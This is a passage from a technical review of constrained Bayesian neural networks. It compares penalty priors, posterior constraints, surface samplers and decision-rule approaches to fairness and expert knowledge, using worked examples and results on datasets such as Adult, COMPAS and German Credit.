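| Applicants | Mean of w₂, no penalty | Mean of w₂, λ = 12 | λ needed for E[w₂²] ≤ 0.04 | Mean of w₂ with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 106 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1,006 | 0.20 |

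Before any data arrive, the two approaches give the same result. With the fixed multiplier, the labels almost entirely determine the result after 1,000 applicants. With the fixed tolerance, the multiplier grows at nearly the same rate as the number of applicants, and the mean never exceeds 0.20.

The constraint also makes the posterior narrower. After 1,000 applicants, the standard deviation of w₂ is 0.045 without a penalty and 0.020 with the constraint, although the constraint adds no evidence about w₂. The width of a constrained posterior therefore reflects the constraint as well as the uncertainty left by the data.

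A stricter limit on E[w₂²] requires a larger multiplier λ. With 10 applicants, lowering the limit from 0.04 to 0.001 raises λ from 17 to about 509, and λ grows without bound as the limit approaches zero.

### Updating the weights and the multiplier together

In a real network nobody can calculate λ* in advance. Chamon and colleagues find it during sampling by alternating two updates:

w ← w − η∇[U(w) + λg(w)] + √(2η) ξ

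λ ← max(0, λ + ηg(w))

The first update is an ordinary Langevin step with the penalty added to the energy U, where η is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The second update raises λ when the current network violates the condition and lowers it when the network satisfies the condition with a margin. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the average of w₂² is 0.91 at λ = 12. This exceeds the tolerance by 0.87, so λ increases, which pulls w₂ towards zero, and λ settles around 1,006.

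Neither update needs the constant c(λ), the main obstacle to learning the multiplier λ of a penalty prior. When networks that break a rule fit the labels better, maximising the evidence lowers λ, whereas these updates raise it until the posterior satisfies the rule.

Three years earlier, Liu, Tong and Liu, in *Sampling with Trustworthy Constraints*, used a group of networks and updated λ with the average of g over the group. They built this into Langevin sampling and Stein variational gradient descent. Chamon and colleagues found that averaging over more samples took longer and did not improve the results in their tests.

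The results of alternating updates can depend on the initial λ and its step size, so a user still has something to tune. Liu and colleagues chose the step size from seven values between 0.001 and 1,000. This choice has milder consequences than the choice of a fixed penalty, because the step size should affect only how λ reaches its final value, while a fixed λ changes the posterior itself.

Liu and colleagues also propose a rule that calculates λ afresh at each step:

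λ = max( 0, ( αE[g] + E[∇log p(w | D) · ∇g + Δg] ) / E[‖∇g‖²] )

Here Δg is the sum of the second derivatives of g with respect to each weight. Without a penalty, a Langevin step changes the average of g at the rate E[∇log p(w | D) · ∇g + Δg], and the penalty reduces that rate by λE[‖∇g‖²]. The formula gives the smallest λ that makes the violation shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt) in continuous time. Second derivatives require a lot of computation for a large network. The version for Stein variational gradient descent needs only first derivatives, but it compares every pair of networks in the group.

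The convergence proofs offer little assurance for BNNs. The main theorem of Chamon and colleagues assumes that U and g are convex, but a neural network's energy is not convex. A second theorem allows some non-convex problems if the sampler takes many Langevin steps between updates of λ. The required number of steps depends on a constant that is large when Langevin sampling converges quickly. For a strongly convex U and a g between −1 and 1, the known lower bound on this constant shrinks like exp(−2λ). At λ = 160, a value from a fairness test below, the bound is around 10⁻¹³⁹. The theorem would then require an impossible number of steps, even though the sampler performed well in that test.

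### Posterior-regularised neural networks

Huang and colleagues applied regularised Bayesian inference to BNNs in 2022. They distinguish soft constraints, which may be violated at a cost, from hard ones, which set a firm limit on the average violation. In their simplest soft version the cost is λ times the violation, so the method minimises

KL(q ‖ posterior) + λE[φ]

By the derivation above, this is ordinary inference with a penalty prior and a fixed multiplier. Only the hard version lets the data determine the multiplier. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the objective:

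minimise KL(q ‖ posterior) + sE[φ] + (ρ/2)E[φ]²

then s ← s + ρE[φ] and ρ ← 1.005ρ

The multiplier s grows as long as the rule is broken. The squared term adds pressure of ρE[φ], so a badly broken rule has a strong effect at once, before s has grown. Each rule has its own s and ρ. The rules can involve gradients as well as outputs. For example, a rule that a curve must never fall sets φ to the size of the slope wherever the slope is negative.

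Huang and colleagues tested the hard version on a curve with one input. The training data covered inputs from 0.1 to 0.65, and the network had to predict up to 1. The constraints required the curve to stay above zero, stay below a given upper bound and never fall. The table shows results at 200 test points, including several runs of an output-constrained BNN (OC-BNN) with weights set by hand. No method violated the lower bound.

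| Method | Weights on the three rules | Points above upper bound | Points where the curve falls | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | none | 77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| OC-BNN | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 84 | 0.036 |
| OC-BNN | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 83 | 0.0083 |
| OC-BNN | 1, 1, 8 | 67 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Hard posterior constraints | 4.4, 14.4, 6.4 (learned) | 0 | 0 | 0.0052 |

With hand-set weights, the upper bound and the rule against falling conflicted, and none of the six combinations that Huang and colleagues tried satisfied both. The learned weights satisfied both, but none of the six combinations was close to them, and an OC-BNN with weights of 4.4, 14.4 and 6.4 should in principle have much the same posterior. The experiment is good evidence that an automatic search saves manual tuning, which matters more as the number of rules grows. It does not show that a posterior constraint can reach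 a distribution that a penalty prior cannot.

The two tests on real data used soft constraints. In one, a network predicted the last 15 seconds of 7,542 aircraft landings in Atlanta from the preceding 35 seconds. The constraints favored predictions in which altitude fell and quantities such as speed stayed within plausible ranges. They reduced the squared error at touchdown by 22% and the error over the full 15 seconds by 6%. Violations of the altitude constraint fell from 675 to 454.

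The other test was to predict the output of a solar power plant, using the operating rule that equipment reduces its power when a component overheats. The squared error fell from 0.0018 to 0.0011. Neither test concerned fairness or used the hard constraints that are the method's main advance.

### Fairness tests on the Adult data

Researchers have tested several of these samplers on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and gender is the protected feature. Chamon and colleagues used Bayesian logistic regression, a model without hidden units. They required the average predicted probability for each gender to be no more than 1 percentage point below the average for everyone. The results on test data were:

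| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, men | 26.2% | 18.1% |
| Average probability, women | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| Average probability, everyone | 19.1% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |

The predicted gap between men and women fell from 21 points to 3, and accuracy fell by 2 points. In the test data, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women actually earned more than $50,000, so the constraint overrode a real difference in the labels. With 32,561 training examples, a penalty prior with a modest fixed multiplier would not reliably have done this.

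The constrained model still misses its target on the test data. The average for women is 2 points below the overall average, twice the permitted shortfall. This is probably because the sampler enforces the condition on the training data, and new people differ from those in that data. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their methods.

The multiplier for men stayed at zero because the ordinary posterior already gave men more than the required average. The multiplier for women was about 160, which is the rate at which the KL divergence from the ordinary posterior would fall if the tolerance were loosened. Loosening the tolerance by a further 0.1 percentage points would lower the divergence by about 0.16.

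Chamon and colleagues found that the constraint changed the weight on gender and also the average weights on holding a bachelor's degree, doing clerical work and age. A requirement about group averages can therefore change how the model ranks two people of the same gender.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a BNN. Their condition was

E[ cov(z, ŷ)² ] ≤ ε

where z is gender, ŷ is the network's prediction, and cov is their covariance over the training data. The version that recalculates λ at each step enforced the condition faster and more strictly than the one with alternating updates. The plotted gaps in positive predictions on test data were roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, with accuracy around 84%.

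The tolerance ε is hard to interpret on this scale. About two thirds of the people in the data are men, so if z is coded as 0 or 1 and ŷ is a probability, the covariance is about 0.22 times the gap in average predictions. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows a gap of about 4.5 points, while 0.01 allows 45 points, more than twice the gap in the unconstrained logistic regression. A small covariance does not ensure demographic parity, because it reflects only the difference in average scores.

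Besides enforcing fairness, Liu and colleagues used their method to make a BNN's predictions monotone in chosen features of the COMPAS data. They did this by limiting the average size of input gradients with the wrong sign. Posterior constraints can thus handle knowledge about features in the same way as knowledge about groups, provided the violation is measurable and differentiable.

Sharrock, Mackey and Nemeth (2023), in *Learning Rate Free Sampling in Constrained Domains*, trained a two-layer BNN on the same income data, with a standard Gaussian prior and 50 particles, each a complete network. They applied the covariance limit to every particle, not just to the average. Their method lowers an energy that attracts networks towards high posterior density and pushes them away from one another. It needs no step size because it treats each gradient as the outcome of a bet and uses the accumulated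 winnings to set how far a network moves.

After 2,000 iterations, this method had a better trade-off between test accuracy and the gender gap than the methods of Liu and colleagues. But Sharrock and colleagues ran those methods with their default settings, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. Fifty networks also describe a distribution over thousands of weights very sparsely, and a limit on those 50 guarantees nothing about other networks that are plausible under the posterior.

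### Keeping every network on a constraint surface

A constraint on an average allows individual networks to break the rule. When Chamon and colleagues restricted a Gaussian variable to values between 1 and 3 in a simple test, about 2% of samples fell outside the range. *Sampling in Constrained Domains with Orthogonal-Space Variational Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Liu and Tong, 2022) instead aims for g(w) = 0 in every sample. The weight settings that satisfy this equation form a surface in weight space.

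Their sampler splits each step into two parts. One part moves the weights straight towards the surface, along ∇g, and stops once g is zero. The other is a Langevin step from which the sampler removes any movement along ∇g, so that it explores without changing g. The removal multiplies the step by the matrix

I − ∇g ∇gᵀ / ‖∇g‖²

and a further correction accounts for the surface's curvature. In the two-weight hiring model, the gap in average scores is g = 0.5w₁ + w₂, and the surface is the line where w₂ = −0.5w₁. A random push of (1, 0) would raise the weight on skill and widen the gap by 0.5. The matrix turns it into (0.8, −0.4), which leaves the gap unchanged.

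Zhang and colleagues prove that their target distribution is the limit of

p(w | D) exp(−λg(w)²)

as λ goes to infinity. A surface constraint is therefore a penalty prior with an infinite multiplier, and no amount of data can outweigh it.

On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues' two-layer BNN had almost no gender gap in training or testing and kept its accuracy high, while the unconstrained samplers had clear gaps. In a test with rules for approving loans, accuracy fell. They suggest that the data and the rules conflicted.

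In the loan test, g was the network's average loss on cases that the rules cover. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, no finite weights make it zero, so the surface g = 0 is empty and the sampler keeps lowering the loss without ever reaching zero. A squared quantity such as cov(z, ŷ)² also causes difficulty, because its gradient vanishes wherever the rule holds and ∇g no longer gives a direction to remove. The covariance itself is a better choice for g.

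Zhang and colleagues also used the method to limit the influence of a poor prior. They set g to the training loss on CIFAR-10, so the sampler had to fit the labels closely. This reduced the test error of a large image network to 4.5%, from 15.0% with ordinary stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling. A cold posterior reached 4.7%, so most of this improvement could come from giving the data more weight.

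The acknowledged limits are that samples lie only near the surface, that the method handles one equation and no inequalities, and that the convergence theory covers only continuous time. *Fast Non-Log-Concave Sampling under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints with Landing* (Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao, 2025) removes the restriction to one equation. Its sampler also separates movement towards the surface from movement along it. It ignores an inequality until the weights reach or cross its boundary, then pushes them slightly back inside.

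The new sampler also approaches the surface faster. In continuous time, it shrinks a violation of 1 as e^(−αt), where α is a chosen rate, while one of the settings that Zhang and colleagues allow shrinks it only as 1/(1 + αt). At αt = 10, the remaining violations are 0.00005 and 0.09, respectively.

Jeon and colleagues tested constraints that required equalised odds and monotone responses to some features on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. The model was a two-layer neural network with between 1,986 and 100,002 weights, although they describe the task as Bayesian logistic regression. The table shows the results for the smallest network. The other three samplers project every step back onto the surface.

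| Sampler | Test loss | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.514 | 63 |
| Constrained Langevin | 0.573 | 1,162 |
| Constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.599 | 526 |
| Constrained generalised hybrid Monte Carlo | 0.600 | 76 |

Jeon and colleagues' sampler was 18 times as fast as constrained Langevin but only about 1.2 times as fast as the quickest competitor, though they call it orders of magnitude faster than the projection methods. It also followed the rules less closely than those methods did. Across all network sizes, its average violations were below 0.005 for the fairness equations and below 0.15 for the monotonicity rules. The projection methods kept violations of the equations below 0.0008 and never broke a monotonicity rule.

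Those stricter results may be weak evidence about useful networks. About 30% of the applicants in German Credit are bad risks, and predicting a 30% risk for everyone gives a loss of about 0.61, which two of the projection methods barely beat. A network with the same output for everyone satisfies equalised odds and every monotonicity rule, so these samplers may have met the constraints largely because they had learned so little. They needed very small steps to remain stable, which would explain the slow learning. The landing sampler did learn, and its results are the best evidence so far that a BNN can come close to equalised odds in every sample.

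Two samplers can also target different posteriors on the same surface. The rules w₂ = 0 and w₂(1 + w₁²) = 0 allow the same networks. The method of Zhang and colleagues divides the density on the surface by ‖∇g‖, which is 1 for the first rule and 1 + w₁² for the second. The second rule therefore makes large values of w₁ less probable only because of how the equation is written. The sampler of Jeon and colleagues targets the density without this factor, so both rules give the same result.

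### Conditioning predictions on linear equations

Marsh and colleagues (2026) correct a network's predictions by treating each linear equation as a measurement whose result was zero, with noise variance r. A prediction that misses the equation by z becomes less probable by a factor of exp(−z²/(2r)), so 1/(2r) acts as a multiplier on z². Their method learns r from the data, whereas a posterior constraint fixes the tolerance, and the multiplier then depends on the data.

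This learning suits physical laws because the measurements should roughly obey them, but for fairness rules it carries the same risk as learning λ from the evidence.

The correction also makes predictions more certain whether or not the equation is true. In the earlier example, a network predicts 3 and 5 with variances 1 and 3. Requiring a total of 10 lowers both variances to 0.75, and so does requiring a total of 100.

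After the correction, the two errors should cancel perfectly, with a covariance of −0.75. Marsh and colleagues keep only the variances so that the model has fewer quantities to learn. The corrected averages of 3.5 and 6.5 still add up to 10, but the sum of independent draws around them varies with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The equation therefore holds for the mean prediction but not for each simulated outcome.

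Marsh and colleagues state that the method covers only linear equalities and leave inequalities and nonlinear relationships to future work. The method therefore does not cover even a simple range limit, such as keeping a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

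## Whether a requirement belongs in a prior

A penalty prior turns both "the grey patch does not determine the digit" and "the hiring model should treat groups alike" into a loss φ with a multiplier, although the first statement is expert knowledge and the second is a desideratum, fairness. Yang and colleagues use one kind of prior for both and consider both uses fully consistent with the Bayesian framework, but there is a serious objection to this.

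### The objection

The likelihood p(D | w) treats one setting of the weights as the process that produced the labels, so a prior over weights is a belief about that process. The requirement that a model be fair expresses what someone wants. Bayesian decision theory represents wants through the utility function, which scores actions, and the decision rule, which picks the action with the highest expected score. On this view, fairness belongs there, and a fairness prior misstates what anyone believes about how the labels were produced.

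Unlike a want, a belief can be proved false. The claim about the patch would be false if the shade still matched the digit in newly collected images. No discovery about applicants could make an employer's wish for equal hiring rates false, though it might lead the employer to give up the wish. Enough labels should overturn a mistaken belief, and they do if the penalty stays fixed as data accumulate, but they should not overturn a requirement meant to override them.

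Mixing a fairness requirement with beliefs about the data also makes the predicted probabilities less accurate for other uses. Suppose 90% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay their loans, and a strong parity prior pulls the average predicted repayment rate for both groups to 85%. A bank that lends to 1,000 people from group 1 then expects 150 defaults and gets 200. With accurate probabilities, it could have approved the same share of each group and known what the policy would cost.

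Whether the objection applies to a rule depends on why the rule is imposed, not on what it is about. A rule to ignore postcodes can be a requirement even where postcodes predict repayment well, and a fairness rule can sometimes express a belief.

### Fairness as a belief about unbiased labels

If the labels record biased decisions, a fairness prior might describe the quantity that the labels should have recorded. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates a "construct space" of the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job, from an "observed space" of measurements, such as years of experience.

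They describe two assumptions about these spaces. Under "what you see is what you get", measurement barely changes the distances between people. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so any large observed difference comes from the measurement.

The "we're all equal" assumption can justify equal outcomes. Suppose the groups are within ε of each other in the construct space, and a decision procedure keeps them within ε′. Friedler and colleagues prove that the procedure's group skew (the distortion between groups relative to the distortion within them) is then at most max(ε, ε′)/δ. Here δ is the size of a random shift they add to prevent division by zero, so the bound is useful only if δ is much larger than both ε and ε′. Without the assumption, equal outcomes can discriminate against a group that actually performs better.

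Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading, in which the groups do differ but decisions should treat them as if they did not. They call the choice between the readings mathematically irrelevant, which is true for their theorems because these involve no learning from data. The choice matters in Bayesian inference, because evidence should change a belief but not a requirement.

### Putting the bias in the likelihood

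A belief about unbiased labels still needs a link to the recorded ones. Let h(x) be the probability that person x has a positive unbiased label. Suppose that in group a, someone records a share nₐ of the true positives as negative and a share qₐ of the true negatives as positive. The probability of a positive record is then

(1 − nₐ) h(x) + qₐ (1 − h(x))

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, train neural networks with a likelihood of this form. They describe the bias as a short program in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. The network outputs h(x), the program converts it into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the actual recorded label. At prediction time they use h(x) alone. They prefer this approach to a fairness constraint partly because definitions of fairness conflict.

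Suppose half of each group is qualified, but managers reject 40% of the qualified people in group 1. The recorded qualification rate is then 30% in group 1 and 50% in the other group. With an ordinary likelihood, the estimate for group 1 approaches 30% as the data outweigh a parity prior. A likelihood that includes the rejection rate (n₁ = 0.4) recovers the true 50%, and more data make the estimate more precise. If the labels are biased, the error is in the likelihood, and a correction there remains effective as data accumulate.

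Leaving the error in place can greatly distort a classifier's decisions. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a labeller who flips a fixed share of one group's positive labels. If 90% of the strong candidates in that group deserve a positive label and the labeller flips half of those labels, only 45% are recorded as positive. Because that is less than half, the classifier that best fits the records rejects every strong candidate in the group.

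Nobody knows n₁, however. A recorded rate of 30% could mean that 50% are qualified and managers reject 40% of them, that 60% are qualified and managers reject half, or that 30% are qualified and managers make no mistakes. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that the best classifier is no longer unique when a program learns the bias rates together with the network. They set the rates from domain knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) reports the same problem when the fair label is completely hidden.

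Here a fairness prior can be useful as a belief. Someone who believes that the groups are equally qualified, and that managers judged group 0 accurately, can infer that half of group 1 is qualified and that n₁ is 0.4. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) uses fairness in a similar way. It assumes that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition and that the recorded labels are as close to them as a given amount of bias allows. It then reweights the training examples to undo the bias.

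No amount of data can override the belief in equal qualification, because the competing explanations fit the records equally well, so the data may never show an error in that belief. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), a critique of Friedler and colleagues, notes that their construct spaces are unknowable.

A partial check is still possible if the bias depends only on a person's group and true label. The recorded rate for any kind of person must then lie between q and 1 − n. If the recorded rates in a group range from l to u and average m, its true rate must be

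at least (m − l)/(1 − l) and at most m/u

If a group consists of two equally common kinds of people with recorded rates of 10% and 50%, the group's true rate is between 22% and 60%. Two groups cannot have equal true rates if their ranges do not overlap. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets could have come from biased labelling of a world with demographic parity. In one example, the two groups' ranges are 1/3 to 5/6 and 1/6 to 2/3, which overlap, so one can still believe that their true rates are equal. Another example dataset is unlikely to have come from such a world.

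Biased labels justify a fairness prior on the unbiased label, provided the likelihood models the bias in the recorded labels. The output-constrained, guiding-function and Banana priors all use an ordinary likelihood for the recorded labels, so this justification does not apply to them as they stand.

### Updating on a loss

Another defence gives up the idea that exp(−λφ) must be the probability of anything. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a prior π(θ) and a loss l(θ, x) that measures how badly a parameter θ fits the information x. In the optimisation form of Bayes' rule, which weighs fit to the data against distance from the prior, they replace the negative log-likelihood with this loss. The new distribution is then

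ν(θ) ∝ exp(−l(θ, x)) π(θ)

The argument for this form rests on a coherence condition. Let ψ be the rule that turns a loss and a prior into a new distribution. Updating on x₁ and then on x₂ should give the same result as updating on both together:

ψ( l(θ, x₂), ψ(l(θ, x₁), π) ) = ψ( l(θ, x₁) + l(θ, x₂), π )

Bissiri and colleagues prove that the distance from the prior must be the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this to hold. They also allow information that has no probability model, such as an expert's declaration that "θ is close to 0". For this declaration they suggest the loss cθ², with c > 0. With θ = w₂ and c = 12, this is the feature-importance penalty from the hiring model.

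Coherence does not determine c. The condition still holds if every loss is multiplied by the same constant, so c could be 0.01 or 1,000. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose the scale and recommend none in particular. One is to choose c so that, under the prior, the scaled loss has the same average as log(π(θ̂)/π(θ)), where θ̂ is the prior's peak. For a standard Gaussian prior on w₂, that log-ratio averages 1/2 and w₂² averages 1, so c is 1/2. The standard deviation of w₂ is then 0.71, compared with 0.20 for c = 12. Another way is to match the posterior's intervals to confidence intervals from repeated sampling, but a single declaration by an expert has no sampling distribution.

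Expressing a wish in this framework also does not make it a belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues that the loss must be calibrated against the prior for the result to keep its probabilistic meaning, and that users must be willing to bet at the odds the result implies. With c = 12, the odds against w₂ exceeding 0.5 in magnitude are about 80 to 1, and an employer who merely wants the group not to matter has no reason to offer those odds.

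One could redefine θ as the network with the best trade-off between fit and fairness, and people can have genuine beliefs about which network that is. The penalty must then be added once for each applicant, because the effect of a single penalty on the trade-off vanishes as the data grow. In the previous section's one-weight hiring model, where w₂ = 1 fits the labels best, a penalty of w₂² per applicant gives a posterior with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.020 after 1,000 applicants.

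The posterior's standard deviation of 0.020 has no clear interpretation. The labels determine the group's effect on the records to within 0.045. The best trade-off is one fifth of that effect, so the labels determine the best trade-off to within 0.009. The posterior's standard deviation matches neither figure because it depends on the scale of the loss.

Posterior constraints avoid part of the objection by keeping the requirement separate from the prior and likelihood, which remain beliefs. The tolerance is then a number that people can debate on its own. But a limit on an average produces the same distribution as a penalty prior with the matching multiplier, so its draws are still networks that someone is willing to use rather than ones they think likely. People who put requirements in priors can also be equally open about them. Yang and colleagues recommend making constraints public and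 reviewable, since an expert could specify them wrongly or even maliciously.

### Fairness in the decision rule

Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Fairness*, develop the alternative that the objection calls for. They leave the posterior alone and choose a decision rule that maximises

(1 − λ) E[utility] − λ E[unfairness]

where λ is between 0 and 1, and both averages run over the models that remain plausible. Their measure of unfairness is the deviation from "balance", which for yes-or-no decisions is equalised odds.

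Averaging models before measuring unfairness can hide it. Suppose two models are equally probable. Under one, a decision rule's acceptance rate for qualified people is 20 percentage points higher in group 0 than in group 1. Under the other, it is 20 points lower. Averaging the models first gives a gap of zero, although the true gap is 20 points whichever model is correct. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore compute the unfairness under each model and then average. They don't require perfect balance under every plausible model, because they prove that sometimes only a rule that ignores all information about the applicant can achieve it.

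On synthetic data with eight candidate models, this approach had the same utility as a rule based on the average model but smaller violations of balance. On the COMPAS data, with 6,000 defendants for training and 1,214 for testing, it did better whenever fairness had any weight. In a version where outcomes became visible only after one of the two decisions, it did better even when fairness had no weight. These tests used small discrete models with exact posteriors, so they don't show how well the method works with the approximate posterior of a BNN.

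The method carries over easily to BNNs. It draws networks from the ordinary posterior, measures the utility and unfairness of each candidate threshold under every draw, and picks the threshold with the best average balance of the two. Because a BNN predicts only labels from inputs, the method also requires a representative sample of people whose groups are known. Changing λ, the weight on unfairness, doesn't require retraining, whereas changing a multiplier in a prior does.

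Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) warn in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* that optimising a decision rule under a fairness constraint can have unwanted consequences. They propose changing the utility function until nobody gains by inferring the protected attribute, and then maximising it without a fairness constraint.

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) derive consistent treatment from the evidence about each subgroup. For N people with identical recorded features, of whom T have positive labels, a uniform prior gives the positive rate a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) posterior. The method must give all N people the same prediction, and a statistical test must not rule that prediction out. If 3 of 6 people have positive labels, the test rules out neither prediction, and the method chooses between them using the broader groups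 to which these people belong. If 51 of 100 do, the test rules out both, and the method abstains.

It abstained for 9.6% of people in the COMPAS data and 50.4% in the Adult data. On the remaining COMPAS cases it was 77.6% accurate, compared with 67% to 69% for three other methods. This is weak evidence of better prediction, because O'Neill and Costello tested the method on the same records they used to build it. Those 5,388 people fall into 1,485 combinations of features, an average of fewer than four people each, so a person's own label could strongly influence the prediction.

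The test also fails to separate beliefs from decisions. O'Neill and Costello acknowledge that it can exclude a positive prediction for a large group with a high positive rate, even though that prediction would be accurate. A bank can lend to everyone in a group with an 80% repayment rate without predicting that everyone will repay.

Neither approach solves the problem of biased labels. O'Neill and Costello call fair inference from unfair evidence an open question and suggest the prior as one place to intervene. The most defensible arrangement is to model the labelling bias in the likelihood, express beliefs about the unbiased label in the prior, and put requirements in the decision rule. In practice, though, someone who publishes a network cannot control the decision rules other people apply to it, whereas a requirement built into the weights is distributed with the network.

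### What a narrow posterior means

Yang and colleagues give an example where outputs must lie between 2.5 and 3 for inputs near zero. The BNN's predictive uncertainty drops sharply there and matches that of an ordinary BNN elsewhere. If the range comes from a physical law, the extra confidence is justified. If someone merely prefers that range, the predictions have become more certain without new evidence.

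The next table gives 95% intervals for w₂ in the one-weight hiring model, with and without the penalty exp(−12w₂²).

| Applicants | Ordinary posterior | Posterior with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.03 to 1.63 | −0.19 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 1.25 | 0.44 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.04 |

With 10 or 100 applicants, the penalised interval is narrower than the ordinary one and excludes 1, the value the labels suggest. A user who interprets the narrow interval as confidence would be wrong about both the size of the group's effect and how well the data determine it.

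This does harm when someone acts on the uncertainty itself. Suppose an employer sends an applicant to a human reviewer whenever the standard deviation of the score exceeds 0.3. After 10 applicants, the standard deviation for someone in group 1 is 0.41 under the ordinary posterior and 0.18 with the penalty. With the penalty, that person would no longer be sent to a reviewer, even though the employer knows no more about group 1. The penalty would also mislead an auditor who wants to know whether past decisions favoured a group, because it hides that effect. This matters less if people use only the final decisions, or if φ encodes well-supported knowledge.

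Reporting both posteriors would let users separate the influence of the labels from that of the requirement. After 100 applicants, a report could give the group's effect as 0.98 ± 0.14 when estimated from the labels and 0.67 ± 0.12 in the model the employer uses. The reviewer and the auditor need the first figure, and the requirement accounts for the difference of 0.31.

Computing the second posterior usually takes a second inference run. Reweighting draws from the ordinary posterior by exp(−λφ) is quicker but works only for mild penalties. If a strict tolerance holds w₂ near 0.20 after 1,000 applicants, the constrained value lies about 18 standard deviations from the ordinary posterior mean, where there are no draws to reweight.

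Even the ordinary posterior measures confidence about the recorded labels. In the earlier example with a recorded rate of 30%, a million records would determine that rate almost exactly. But if managers may have rejected up to half of the qualified people, the share who are qualified could still be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

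## What it means for a Bayesian network to satisfy a constraint

The posterior of a BNN contains many networks, each with its own parity gap. If an employer says that the BNN has a gap below 5 percentage points, this could mean that the averaged prediction satisfies the constraint, that the violation is small on average over the networks, or that nearly every network satisfies the constraint. For a rule about inputs, such as individual fairness, the claim could also cover every possible input or only those tested.

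### When violations cancel

Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two networks whose average probabilities have parity gaps of +0.2 and −0.2, like the two models in the previous section. Let g(w) be the gap of network w, and let the tolerance be 0.05.

| Claim | Quantity to check | Limit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The averaged prediction satisfies parity | Gap of the averaged prediction | 0.05 | 0 |
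| Parity holds on average over the networks | Average of g² | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Nearly every network satisfies parity | Share of networks with a gap above 0.05 | 5% | 100% |

The averaged prediction passes and the other two checks fail. For predicted probabilities, it makes no difference whether one averages first over people or over networks, so the gap of the averaged prediction is always E[g(w)], and opposite gaps cancel. Squared gaps cannot cancel:

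E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

A limit of 0.0025 on the average squared gap therefore also keeps the averaged prediction within 0.05. By Chebyshev's inequality, however, up to a quarter of the individual networks could still have gaps of 0.1 or more.

The posterior constraints described earlier differ in what they enforce. Chamon and colleagues limited a signed average of predicted probabilities, which constrains only the averaged prediction. Liu and colleagues limited an average square. The surface methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Jeon and colleagues aim for compliance in every sample.

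Averaging never makes individual fairness worse. If f̄ is the averaged prediction, then for any two people

|f̄(x′) − f̄(x″)| ≤ E|f_w(x′) − f_w(x″)|

If every network gives any two similar people probabilities within 0.05 of each other, the networks' average does too. If only 95% of the networks do, the average probabilities can differ by up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.10, because each of the remaining networks could give the two people probabilities that differ by as much as 1.

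### Decisions and deployment

After thresholding, the networks' average gap is no longer related to the gap of their average prediction. In the next example, two equally weighted networks score two people from each group.

| Person | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, first person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Group 0, second person | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Group 1, first person | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
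| Group 1, second person | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.55 under each network, and at a threshold of 0.5 each network accepts one person from each group. Every network therefore satisfies parity exactly, in both scores and decisions. But at the same threshold, the averaged model accepts half of group 0 and all of group 1. At a threshold of 0.6, it would accept nobody from group 1. This can happen whenever the networks disagree more about one group than the other, which is likely if that group has fewer training examples.

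Someone who deploys the averaged model should measure the gap in that model's decisions, because the averaged model can violate the constraint even when every sampled network complies. If someone instead draws one network and keeps it, perhaps because running 100 networks takes too much computation, nearly every network needs to comply.

A third option is to draw a fresh network for each person. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example with two equally likely classifiers that favour opposite groups. Each has a gap of 1, but the randomised classifier has a gap of 0. They warn that this 0 may not represent the classifier's actual fairness. It correctly describes the long-run rates when each person gets a fresh draw, but if one draw is kept for everybody, the actual gap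 is 1.

### Fair on paper, unfair in most draws

In September 2026, Panero and colleagues measured how far a posterior can deviate from a requested level of fairness. They used Bayesian linear and logistic regressions with the unfairness budget described earlier, which caps R², the protected features' share of the predictor's variance. They chose the penalty so that R² equalled the budget at the point estimate of the weights, then drew 200 sets of weights from the posterior and computed R² for each. They simulated samples of 100 or 500 people with two protected features and two others, set the correlations between the two kinds to 0.1 or 0.3, and tested budgets of 0.05 and 0.1.

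The point estimates met the budget, but the posterior probability of exceeding it was above one half. With the higher correlation, some of the posterior was 50% above the budget. Larger samples narrowed the spread.

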